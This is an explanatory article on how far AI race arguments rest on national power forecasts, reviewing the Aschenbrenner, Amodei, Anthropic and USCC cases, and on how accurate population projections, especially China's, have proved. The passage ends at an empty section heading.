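# The reliability of the national power forecasts behind AI race arguments

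## What AI race arguments claim about national power

National power is a state's ability to get its way against other states. Analysts usually estimate it from a country's economy, population, armed forces and technology. Governments have long paid for forecasts of these, such as how many people of working age a country will have in thirty years, when one economy will outgrow another, or how many missiles an adversary will field. In the 2020s, people began using these forecasts in the debate over artificial intelligence. An AI race argument is an argument that a country should develop AI faster, or refuse to slow down, because a rival would otherwise gain a dangerous lead. Most published examples come from the United States, and the rival is nearly always China.

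American companies have the strongest AI models today, so anyone who argues that the United States must hurry has to forecast where China will stand in two, ten or thirty years and what it will do then. Critics dispute both the forecasts and the policies that advocates base on them.

### The arguments as their authors made them

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the mental work people do) around 2027. The chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares a lead in superintelligence, the AI far beyond the best human minds that he expects to follow AGI, to the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292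 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner attributes that result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He argues that billions of automated scientists could make the same progress very quickly, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might give as large a military advantage. Such a lead might even let the leader find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. If AI systems improve one another fast enough, he thinks a lead of months could be enough.

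Aschenbrenner then argued that China could compete by building more and stealing American algorithms. China could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he judged Huawei's version only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American labs to be well ahead on algorithms, perhaps by the equivalent of a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. But he thought their security was so weak that China could steal the algorithms, and he wanted the labs secured before the key breakthroughs leaked "in the next 12-24 months".

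The lead would also help with safety. A two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months during the most dangerous period to check that its systems were under control, which a two-month lead would not allow. Aschenbrenner calls an early treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He favours a deal later, once China can see that it will lose, in which the United States would offer noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of the technology.

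Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related case with more weight on repression. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and the one with the clearest path to an AI-run police state. His main proposal is to deny China chips and the machines that make them. He wrote that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very probably arrive within those same years. Denying chips would then give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. Amodei therefore wants the lead partly in order to slow down a little. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that if the two countries were level at every stage, both would find it rational to keep pushing.

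Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington tightens its export controls and stops Chinese labs from using the outputs of American models to copy them, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months while spreading faster through China's economy and army. To show what a few months can mean, Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

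The best-known official text making an AI race argument is the *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on China. All twelve commissioners approved the report in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Commission reasoned that whichever country leads in key technologies, above all those that reward the first mover, will shift the balance of power in its favour and benefit economically far into the century. It described the two countries as roughly even across critical technologies as a whole, with the United States ahead in AI models, computing power and advanced chips, and China ahead in batteries.

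Official statements from 2026 share this concern but propose different remedies. In June President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* places the memorandum within an agenda of keeping American technological dominance over China. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, names foreign states "with growing economic power" as challengers to American technology and military dominance, but acknowledges significant uncertainty about when some fast-moving technologies will affect national security. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on a different danger, dependence on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models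 are cheap and nearly as capable as the leading ones, and the chairmen fear that they will become embedded in American networks as Huawei's telecoms equipment did.

### Forecasts, projections and errors

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, and anyone can later score it against the outcome. Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is a forecast. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 if both companies keep to their roadmaps. Readers often mistake projections for forecasts, and a projection can be far from the outcome even if its arithmetic is correct.

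A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2028 has a horizon of two years. The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For example, if two of twenty countries whose economies once grew at 8 percent a year kept up that pace for another decade, the base rate for keeping it up is 10 percent.

The average error of a set of forecasts is the typical size of their misses, whatever the direction, while bias is consistent error in one direction. A forecaster who overestimates growth by two percentage points one year and underestimates it by two the next has an average error of two points and no bias. One who overestimates it by two points every year has the same average error and a bias of two points. Scattered misses tend to cancel over many forecasts, but errors from consistently overrating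 or underrating a rival do not.

### The rival will overtake

The forecasts that race arguments need come in three kinds, according to where they place the rival. In the first the rival is rising, and time is on its side. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A country's power depends largely on the size of its economy and industry. (A claim about how power works, with no date.)
2. China's economy will outgrow that of the United States. (Forecast; the horizon is usually a decade or more.)
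3. China will turn its size into what AI needs: chips, electricity and data centres. (Forecast; Aschenbrenner's horizon, from 2024, was a few years.)
4. China will use the resulting strength against American interests. (Forecast of conduct, seldom with a date.)
5. The United States should therefore extend its lead in AI while it is still the stronger party. (Conclusion.)

The White House's phrase about growing economic power depends on the first two premises. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't need the second, because a country can build the larger power station without having the larger economy. He also reverses the first premise. In his account, if superintelligence and robots push growth into the tens of percent a year, the AI leader's economy will dwarf all others within at most a decade, making GDP a result of the lead in AI rather than its source.

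Anyone who asserts the second premise has to choose a measure. Nominal GDP is a country's yearly output converted into dollars at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for differences in prices between countries. If a haircut costs 5 dollars in Chengdu and 30 in Chicago, nominal GDP counts the Chinese haircut as a sixth of the American one, while PPP counts the two as about equal. China's economy passed that of the United States in the 2010s by PPP but is still smaller at market exchange rates. A crossover date, the year one country's GDP is forecast to pass another's, therefore means little unless the forecaster names the measure.

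### The rival is about to peak

Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, and Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, reversed the picture in their book *Danger Zone* (2022). They see a China whose rise is nearly over. Its workforce is shrinking, its growth is slowing, and its neighbours are drawing together against it. Brands and Beckley find this more dangerous than a steady rise, because a state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. Their historical models include Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, two powers that had risen fast, saw their prospects narrowing and gambled. The argument has this form:

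1. China's growth and workforce will decline for decades. (Forecast; the demographic part rests on population projections.)
2. China's leaders know this, or soon will. (A claim about beliefs, and partly a forecast.)
3. Powers that rise fast and then stall tend to take greater risks while they are still strong. (A generalisation from past cases, which works as a base rate.)
4. The risk of war, above all over Taiwan, is therefore highest in the 2020s. (Forecast; horizon of under ten years from 2022.)
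5. The United States should strengthen itself and its allies at once, with whatever it can field quickly. (Conclusion.)

Brands and Beckley wrote chiefly about war and deterrence, but their thesis enters the AI debate because forecasts for AGI and for China's readiness to invade Taiwan both fall near 2027. Aschenbrenner called this an "eerie convergence", and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. He also gives a version in which AI itself closes the window for action, so a government that expects a rival to pull ahead permanently has a strong motive to disable the rival's computing clusters while it still can. The USCC came close to the thesis in 2024, when it wrote that China would pursue its ambitions even as its economy falters and that Xi Jinping's concentration of personal authority has raised the risk of miscalculation.

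The two arguments considered so far depend on opposite forecasts for the 2030s and after. In the first, China keeps growing faster than America, and in the second, its growth fades. Advocates of both call for urgency now, either because they expect America's position to get worse or because they think a desperate China may act before that position improves.

### The rival is some months behind

The third kind of forecast is about AI itself. The AI gap is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually given in months. What turns a gap of months into a question of national survival is the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term for an advantage big enough to allow complete domination of the world. In race arguments it generally means a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Aschenbrenner's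 own phrase is "decisive military advantage", and a forum digest of his series, *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, translates it into Bostrom's. The steps are these:

1. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a certain number of months. (An estimate of the present. In May 2026 Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.)
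2. AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies will arrive by a certain date. (Forecast; about 2027 for Aschenbrenner, a horizon of three years, and 2028 for Anthropic, a horizon of two.)
3. AI will then speed up AI research, so that the leader's advantage feeds on itself. (Forecast for the months and years after that date.)
4. A lead of a certain length will at that point be decisive. (Forecast; one to three years for Aschenbrenner, possibly only months.)
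5. The American lead will be too short, or will vanish, unless Washington acts. (Projection, because it depends on chip exports, theft and copying.)
6. Washington should act now. (Conclusion.)

Amodei's case for withholding chips works only if powerful AI arrives before China can make enough good chips of its own. If AI took fifteen years and Chinese chipmakers took eight, the controls would stop working before they mattered. The argument also depends heavily on step 3, where Amodei describes a loop in which each generation of AI designs the next. The first country to enter the loop may pull far ahead of the rest, even if its lead is small at first. Without the loop, an eight-month lead would stay at about eight months, and step 4 would need some other support.

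The fifth premise concerns policy, and Anthropic's scenarios are projections in the strict sense. In the favourable scenario, Chinese labs would not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The company also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much compute (the computing power available to train and run AI models) as China's AI sector.

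Anthropic disagrees with Aschenbrenner on the fourth premise. It objects that the word "race" suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest over four things: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. A country with slightly weaker models could still gain ground on the other three, for instance by putting its models into factories and the army sooner. In this view, the length of a lead in months matters a great deal, but no particular length settles the outcome.

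## How population projections are made and how accurate they have been

The argument that China is about to peak depends on a forecast that its workforce will shrink for decades, and GDP forecasts usually start from the number of workers. Population forecasts are also the easiest to check, because demographers have published projections for most of the world since the 1950s and other demographers have since measured their errors. The most widely used projections come from the United Nations, which normally revises them every two years. The latest edition, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), starts from a population of 8.2 billion in 2024.

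### The cohort-component method

The United Nations uses the cohort-component method. So do the two other leading producers of world projections, the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. A cohort is everyone born in the same period, and the components are deaths, births and migration. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Count the people in each age group, with men and women separate.
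2. Apply death rates, to find how many in each group will survive the next period.
3. Multiply the women of childbearing age by the birth rates for their ages, and add the babies who survive.
4. Add the people who move in and subtract those who leave.
5. Move everyone up one age group, and start again from the new count.

For the third step, demographers usually summarize birth rates with the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. At a rate of about 2.1, each generation replaces the one before it. Two children replace their parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth.

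An invented country of 100 million people, half of them women in every age group, can be projected forward 20 years in one step. The UN does the same arithmetic in single years. In this example, women have all their children between 20 and 39, and the total fertility rate is 1.4. The country has 15 million women of those ages at the start and 9.9 million at the end, an average of about 12.45 million. Over the 20 years they have about 17.4 million children (12.45 million × 1.4), and 99 percent survive. The example also assumes that, near the end of the period, one million more people aged 20 to 39 arrive than leave.

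| Age | Start (millions) | Share surviving 20 years | 20 years later (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 20 | 99% | 17.3 (the new births) |
| 20–39 | 30 | 98% | 20.8 (19.8 survivors and 1 million migrants) |
| 40–59 | 30 | 90% | 29.4 |
| 60 and over | 20 | 40% | 35.0 (27 from the group below, 8 from this one) |
| Total | 100 | | 102.5 |

The total population has hardly changed, but the country now has about 10 million fewer adults under 60 and 15 million more people over 60. This arithmetic is not in dispute. A projection goes wrong when the starting count or the rates for deaths, births or migration are wrong.

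### How the UN sets future fertility

Fertility is the hardest rate to choose and, over several decades, the one that matters most. The UN's statisticians divide each country's history into a period of high fertility, a long decline, and a period of low fertility. For a country where fertility is still declining, they estimate the pace from its own past and from what happened in other countries at the same level. For a country in the low period, they let the rate vary from year to year but pull it back towards a long-run level, which they estimate partly from countries where fertility fell very low and then rose. The UN publishes the central path as its medium variant, between a high and a low one. This variant still includes partial recoveries, such as South Korea's, where the rate climbs from about 0.7 births per woman to around 1.3 by the end of the century.

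Forecasters used to assume a much fuller recovery in fertility. *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?* (Eberstadt and Norrick, 2026) recounts that for decades demographers expected one region after another to settle at a little over two births per woman. They reasoned that death rates fall first, birth rates follow, and the two meet again at a new balance. They also had a good technical reason to distrust very low birth rates. If women begin to have their first child at 30 instead of 27, the yearly rate drops for some years and later recovers, even if each woman ends up with as many children as her mother had. Demographers call this a tempo effect. Sweden seemed to confirm the expected recovery when its rate rose from about 1.5 in 1999 to nearly 2 in 2010, but by 2024 the rate had dropped to about 1.4. The United Nations no longer expects a full recovery in the countries with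 the lowest fertility. It lists 24 countries with fertility below 1.4 and populations already past their peak, and puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1 percent.

That 0.1 percent comes from a newer kind of projection. Since 2015 the UN has published probabilities alongside its central path (Alexander and Raftery, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*). Statisticians simulate many possible futures for each country, and a 95 percent range contains 95 of every 100 of them. If births, deaths and migration continue to follow roughly the patterns in the past data, the outcome should fall inside such a range about 95 times in 100. The range doesn't account for the chance that those patterns will change. In its 2013 projections the UN put the probability that world population would stop growing this century at about 30 percent. By 2024 it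 had raised this to 80 percent, partly because births in some of the largest countries, especially China, were lower than it had expected.

Population Connection's *UN population scenarios* describes the UN's older high and low variants as the central path with half a child per woman added or subtracted. The variants shift every country in the same direction at once and have no probabilities attached, although they are easy to mistake for a probability range.

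### How the world forecasts turned out

Projections of the world's population in 2000 are the best-studied test of accuracy. The US National Research Council's review of population forecasting, *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), compared old projections with the UN's estimate of 6.06 billion people for that year. The UN's 1958 projection of 6.28 billion was 3.6 percent too high. Rodolfo Bulatao's *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* used the review's data to summarize eleven world forecasts made since 1957. They missed the 2000 population by an average of 2.6 percent, and ten of the eleven came within 4 percent. The worst was the UN's 1968 projection, which was 7 percent too high.

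The results are similar for other target years. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared UN projections from 1968 onward with the latest estimates for each decade up to 2020. Most were off by 1 to 2 percent, and none by more than 5 percent. The article found a smaller error in the 1968 projection than the Council did, partly because the UN has since raised its estimate of the population in 2000. The UN often revises its estimates of past populations, and between 1951 and 1996 it changed its figure for the world's population in 1950 seventeen times.

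The 2.6 percent should be treated with caution because the eleven forecasts were all for the same year, so they amount to much less than eleven independent tests. Every UN projection of the 2000 population that the Council checked was also too high, mainly because fertility began to fall faster around 1990 and none of the forecasts from the 1970s and 1980s included this change. China, Bangladesh, India and Russia accounted for most of that fall.

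### Errors for single countries

A race argument needs population forecasts for one or two countries, and these have been much less accurate than forecasts for the world. In an appendix to its review, the National Research Council measured the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low, at each horizon in nine sets of projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. For comparison, it also tried a crude method that continued each country's growth rate from the previous five years.

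| Years ahead | Average miss, single countries | The same, if the starting population had been right | Continuing the last five years' growth | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 14.2% | 12.6% | 18.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% | 3.3% |

The fair comparison is between the third and fourth columns, because the Council gave the crude method correct starting populations. Five years ahead, the demographers' projections were barely more accurate than the crude method's. Their advantage grows with the horizon because they account for how many young people are about to reach childbearing age, which the crude method leaves out. The 30-year figure for the world comes from a single forecast, made by the UN in 1973.

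These averages give every country equal weight, so Djibouti counts as much as India. For countries of over 100 million people, projections made 20 years ahead missed by an average of 4 percent, compared with 19 percent for countries of under a million. Forecasters take more care over large countries, and sudden migration changes their populations less. The 4 percent figure is therefore a better guide than the overall averages to the error in a forecast for the United States or China.

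Half of the error in projections five years ahead came from errors in the starting population count. In the most extreme case, Nigeria's 1991 census led forecasters to cut their estimates of its population by almost 30 percent. Wars, oil booms and collapses of order also caused large errors. The Council counted about two dozen countries, including Kuwait and Liberia, where the yearly growth rate rose or fell by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next. Errors for those countries were two to three times as large as for others. Deaths have usually been easier to forecast, but the Soviet Union was an exception. Every projection after 1970 showed life expectancy there rising, but it stayed between 67.5 and 69.5 years.

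Errors this big can still produce an accurate world total because some are too high and others too low. Bulatao's tables give each country's error per thousand of the world's population. In the UN's 1984 projections for 2000, which started from 1980, India was 7.9 per thousand too low and Nigeria 8.1 per thousand too high. With a world population of 6.06 billion, that is about 48 million people too few in India and 49 million too many in Nigeria. India's projection was off by about 5 percent and Nigeria's by more than 40 percent, but together they changed the world total by about a million people, or 0.02 percent.

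Only some of these errors cancel reliably. If forecasters miss a migrant's move from Mexico to the United States, they count one person too many in Mexico and one too few in the United States, so the errors offset each other in the world total. An error in India's births has no such link to an error in Nigeria's census. Bulatao therefore warned that future world projections could become less accurate largely by chance, if country errors happened to fall in the same direction. The Council had already seen some of this in the 1990s, when fertility fell faster than expected in several large countries at once and the world error grew.

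### The United States, India and Japan

Forecasters have consistently projected too few Americans. Bulatao found that the United States was one of the five largest sources of underestimation in nearly every forecast he examined, usually because the starting count was slightly low and migration exceeded forecasters' assumptions. The World Bank's 1983 forecast of the U.S. population in 2000 was about 15 million too low, and migration explains the whole shortfall, because the Bank had assumed about 16 million too few migrants. Migration is the hardest component to project in any country. The Council found that forecasters got even the direction of net migration right only about 60 percent of the time. Migration to the United States also depends on laws and enforcement that can change with an election.

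The UN's errors in forecasting India's population came mainly from births. Its 1973 forecast for 2000 included about 63 million too many births. The forecast also started from a population count that was about 22 million too low, which partly offset the error and left the total about 46 million too high. By 1984 the UN had overcorrected and expected about 49 million too few births. Both totals were off by roughly 5 percent, the first too high and the second too low.

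Japan has had little migration and good records, so the errors in its population projections have come almost entirely from fertility. In 1997 the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, which makes the government's official projections, assumed that the fertility rate would recover to about 1.6 in the long run. It cut the figure to about 1.4 in 2002 and to 1.26 in 2006, then raised it to 1.44 in 2017 after a small rise in births. The actual rate then fell again, to about 1.15 in 2024, well below anything in the Institute's central projection. Each time, the Institute assumed a long-run rate close to the recent one or somewhat above it.

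The latest projections from the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, range from 1.22 children per woman in the low variant to 1.62 in the high one, or 0.2 either side of the central figure of 1.42. Both variants are lower than in the previous round. Japan's 1997 forecast missed by more than 0.4 children per woman, so a band of this width would not have included the actual rate.

### Why adults are easier to forecast than births

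Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2046 is already alive. To forecast their number, a demographer needs a good count of today's population, death rates for ages at which few people die, and a guess about migration. To forecast the number of children in 2046, the demographer also has to predict how many children women will choose to have, including some who are now young girls.

The Norwegian demographer Nico Keilman measured how errors in old UN forecasts varied by age, and the National Research Council extended his analysis. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12 percent too many children under 5 and 12 percent too few people aged 80 and over. It had overestimated births and underestimated how quickly old people's death rates would fall. For people aged roughly 15 to 64, errors for the major world regions stayed within 2 percent. Keilman found the same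 pattern for the youngest and oldest in forecasts by national offices in Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

The range of ages that can be projected reliably narrows as the horizon lengthens, because more of the population has not yet been born. It runs from 20 to 64 for a projection 20 years ahead, and from 25 to 64 for one 25 years ahead. If the invented country's fertility rate turned out to be 1.9 instead of 1.4, it would have about 6 million more children after 20 years, but the same 50.2 million adults aged 20 to 59. After another 20 years, with the same death rates and no further migration, the extra children would have grown up, and the country would have 43.6 million adults of those ages instead of 37.5 million, or 16 percent more. The gap would then widen further because the extra adults would have children of their own.

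Claims about how many workers or potential recruits a large country will have in 2040 have a strong basis, unless migration changes a great deal. Claims about 2070 are less reliable because they depend on guesses about fertility, and past guesses were poor. The Council found that fertility projections made 20 years ahead were off by an average of 0.8 children per woman across all countries.

Age structure also gives populations momentum, so they keep growing or shrinking for decades after fertility changes. Suppose the invented country had started with 40 million people under 20 and 30, 20 and 10 million in the successively older groups, and that women had an average of 2.1 children. It would still grow from 100 million to 127 million in 20 years, because so many young women would be reaching childbearing age. The United Nations attributes 79 percent of the world's population growth up to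 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum.

Momentum can also prolong a population decline. In countries whose populations have already peaked, the UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to fall by a third between 2024 and 2054. Even a strong recovery in births per woman would then produce few babies, so government efforts to reverse a decline achieve less each decade.

### The 2026 dispute over the world peak

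The UN has lowered its projections of world population and now expects an earlier peak, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. In 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University argued in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that the peak is much closer. They fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, splitting each country's path into a part common to the whole world and a trend of its own. The common part peaked in 1978. 219 of the countries' own trends point downward, and none has levelled off. They conclude that humanity is probably already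 below replacement fertility, which has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. Their model puts the peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report on the paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

The two sides agree fairly closely on current fertility but differ on the next thirty years. The UN gave a world fertility rate of 2.25 for 2024, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate about 2.2 or lower for 2026. The world's replacement level is a little above 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. The UN's momentum figure would by itself take the world population to about 9.6 billion by 2054. For the population to peak at 9.0 billion instead, fertility would have to fall far enough below replacement to offset about 600 million of that growth.

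Other forecasters have reached similar numbers with different methods. *Global population could peak below 9 billion in 2050s* (2023) reports an Earth4All projection that population will peak just below 9 billion around 2050. In *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie says it thinks a peak of 8.9 billion by 2053 is possible. Official forecasts remain much higher. The US Census Bureau expects 10.23 billion people in 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026).

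Past world projections erred on the high side and missed the faster fall in births around 1990, which supports forecasters who expect the UN to be too high again. But if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, the Census Bureau's figure for 2060 is at least 13 percent too high, an unprecedented error nearly twice the worst miss for 2000. World forecasts have been accurate partly because errors for some countries offset errors for others. When fertility falls in almost every country at once, the errors no longer cancel out, so a large error is more plausible than past averages suggest.

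Neither side has good evidence about what happens after a long period of very low fertility. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, modeled fertility both staying below replacement and recovering, and treated both as scenarios. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they do not know whether fertility will recover. Their best guess is a small rebound as postponed births arrive, with East Asia stuck near one child per woman and northern Europe holding near 1.5. They add that AI or a change in the makeup of the population could change these outcomes.

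The UN would normally have published a revision in July 2026. The Overpopulation Project, which campaigns for smaller populations, says in *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) that the release has slipped to 2027, partly because of cuts in aid. In October the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as current. The next revision will matter most for forecasts that reach past the middle of the century, because for the 2030s and early 2040s the two camps are counting mostly the same adults, apart from recent births in countries with poor records.

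## China's population: what was projected and what happened

On 1 January 2016 China replaced its one-child policy with a two-child limit for all married couples. The National Health and Family Planning Commission, the ministry that enforced the birth limits, expected 17.5 to 21 million births a year from 2016 to 2020 as a result, up from 16.55 million in 2015. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China reports this forecast in *Population Control* (2017). Wang Pei'an, the ministry's deputy director, expected the total fertility rate to stay around 1.8 over those five years, according to ChinaFile's *‘Two-Child Policy’ Driving Mini Baby Boom in China* (2016).

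China's cabinet, the State Council, planned on similar numbers. Its national plan expected a population of 1.45 billion by 2030 (*China issues national plan on population development*, 2017). According to 张's Chinese news report *2030年中国人口将有哪些变化?*, the plan also forecast 1.42 billion people in 2020 and a peak around 2030.

| | Official forecast, 2016–2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year, 2016 to 2020 | 17.5 to 21 million | 17.86, 17.23, 15.23, 14.65 and 12.0 million |
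| Total fertility rate, 2016 to 2020 | about 1.8 | 1.3 in 2020 |
| Population in 2020 | about 1.42 billion | 1.41 billion |
| Population in 2030 | about 1.45 billion | 1.405 billion at the end of 2025, and falling |
| Peak population | around 2030 | 2021 |
| Share aged 60 or over in 2030 | about 25% | 23% at the end of 2025 |

The birth figures for 2018 to 2020 come from Caixin, a Chinese business publisher. Births were within the ministry's range in 2016 and below it in every later year. Births from 2016 to 2020 totaled about 77 million, at least 10 million below the forecast. They kept falling after 2020, except in 2024, the Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives 10.62 million births for 2021, 9.56 million for 2022, 9.02 million for 2023, 9.54 million for 2024 and 7.92 million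 for 2025.

Deaths in China have exceeded births since 2022. In 2025 there were 11.31 million deaths, and the population fell by 3.39 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). To reach 1.45 billion by 2030, China would have to add 45 million people in five years.

The forecast for the total in 2020 looks much better than the forecast for births, for two reasons. First, a total of 1.4 billion changes slowly, so 5 million fewer births than forecast in one year lowers it by about a third of one percent. Second, the 2020 census counted more people than the bureau's earlier estimates implied. The bureau estimates the population from sample surveys between censuses, and China Daily's *Population 2017* (2018) gives its estimate for the end of 2017 as 1.390 billion. Adding the births of the next three years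 and subtracting about 10 million deaths a year gives 1.40 billion for 2020, but the census counted 1.41 billion.

Even the number of births in 2016 is uncertain. The bureau published 17.86 million, and the family planning ministry, which used a different method, published 18.46 million. The outside experts Yi Fuxian and Huang Wenzheng thought the number was 12 to 13 million. After the 2020 census, the bureau raised its 2016 figure to 18.83 million and its figures for the years between the censuses by about a million births a year on average, according to Huanqiu's *人口普查数据和往年数据为何存在差异?* (2021). If the census is right, Yi and Huang's estimate for 2016 was far too low, though they were right that the boom would be small and short.

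### Nine projections checked against the 2010s

Forecasters outside the Chinese government also failed to predict the turn. Dai, Shen and Cheng (2022), in *Evaluation and analysis of the projected population of China*, compared the medium scenarios of nine projection sets with the official population from 2010 to 2020. They calculated the average error and the bias of each set. A plus sign means the set's figures were too high overall.

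| Projection set | Published | Average error | Bias | Fertility rate assumed for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 2020 | 0.4% | +0.1% | 1.80 |
| Wittgenstein Centre | 2018 | 0.7% | +0.7% | 1.44 |
| CEPAM (migration research centre) | 2019 | 0.8% | +0.8% | 1.47 |
| NIES (Japanese environment institute) | 2017 | 1.2% | −0.6% | 1.40 |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 2020 | 1.2% | +1.2% | 1.46 |
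| IIASA (systems analysis institute) | 2017 | 1.3% | −1.2% | 1.40 |
| Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology | 2019 | 1.3% | −1.3% | 1.69 |
| SEDAC (data centre) | 2020 | 1.3% | −1.3% | 1.40 |
| United Nations | 2019 | 1.8% | +1.8% | 1.69 |

Dai and colleagues print errors a hundred times larger than those in the table above, including 176.28 percent for the UN. Those can't be percentages, because all nine sets of projections put China's peak population between 1.38 and 1.45 billion, and the actual population in 2020 was 1.41 billion. The table is based on reading them as hundredths of a percent.

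The UN's projections were the least accurate and were too high in every year. This is partly because the UN and the Chinese government disagree about the country's current population. The UN's estimates have been above the official ones since the 1970s, and its estimate for the middle of 2023 was still about 13 million higher than the government's count for the end of that year.

Errors of around 1 percent were easy to achieve because all nine sets came out between 2017 and 2020, when much of the decade they covered was already over. They did badly at predicting when growth would stop, which mattered most. China's population growth slowed from 2017, but only the Wittgenstein Centre's figures show a slowdown before 2020. The forecast peaks range from 2024 to 2034 and average 2028. The population peaked in 2021, three years before the earliest of them.

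Dai and colleagues also checked the Tsinghua and Nanjing projections province by province. Both showed growth in six northern provinces that were losing people, including Heilongjiang and Jilin, and too little growth in Guangdong and Zhejiang, which drew many migrants. These errors cancel in the national total, just as country errors cancel in the world total.

### The UN's figure for 2100

The UN's projections for China have changed more than those for almost any other large country. In July 2024, analysts at the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank, compared the last three revisions.

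| UN revision | Average fertility rate assumed up to 2050 | Average assumed for 2051–2100 | Population in 2050 | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 1.40 billion | 1,065 million |
| 2022 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.31 billion | 767 million |
| 2024 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.26 billion | 633 million |

Between 2019 and 2024, the UN lowered its central projection of China's population in 2100 by 432 million people, more than the present population of the United States. The 2019 projection is above even the UN's 2024 high variant of 954 million. The projection for 2050 fell by only 10 percent over the same revisions, compared with 41 percent for 2100.

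Of the nine sets of projections for China that Dai and colleagues studied, Nanjing's was the highest, with 1.24 billion people in 2100. The UN's 2019 projection and Tsinghua's were a little over 1 billion, and the other six were below 900 million. The latest US Census Bureau projection is 662 million, according to Asiabits' *This is how much China’s population is projected to shrink by 2100*. The UN's projection is now close to the Census Bureau's, but this agreement isn't strong evidence for either, because both reflect the same recent collapse in births.

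The 2024 figure still assumes that fertility will partly recover. The UN put China's fertility rate at 1.00 in 2023 and expects it to average 1.28 in the second half of the century. Its low variant, in which the rate averages 0.67 up to 2050 and 0.78 afterwards, gives 406 million people in 2100. If the rate stayed at 1.00, the population would be between 406 and 633 million. *China's population facing 'largest absolute population loss', UN says* (Sun, 2024) reports that the UN gives a 50 percent chance that China will lose more than half its population by 2100, and that it warns its longer-range figures are more uncertain.

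### Why the forecasts were too high

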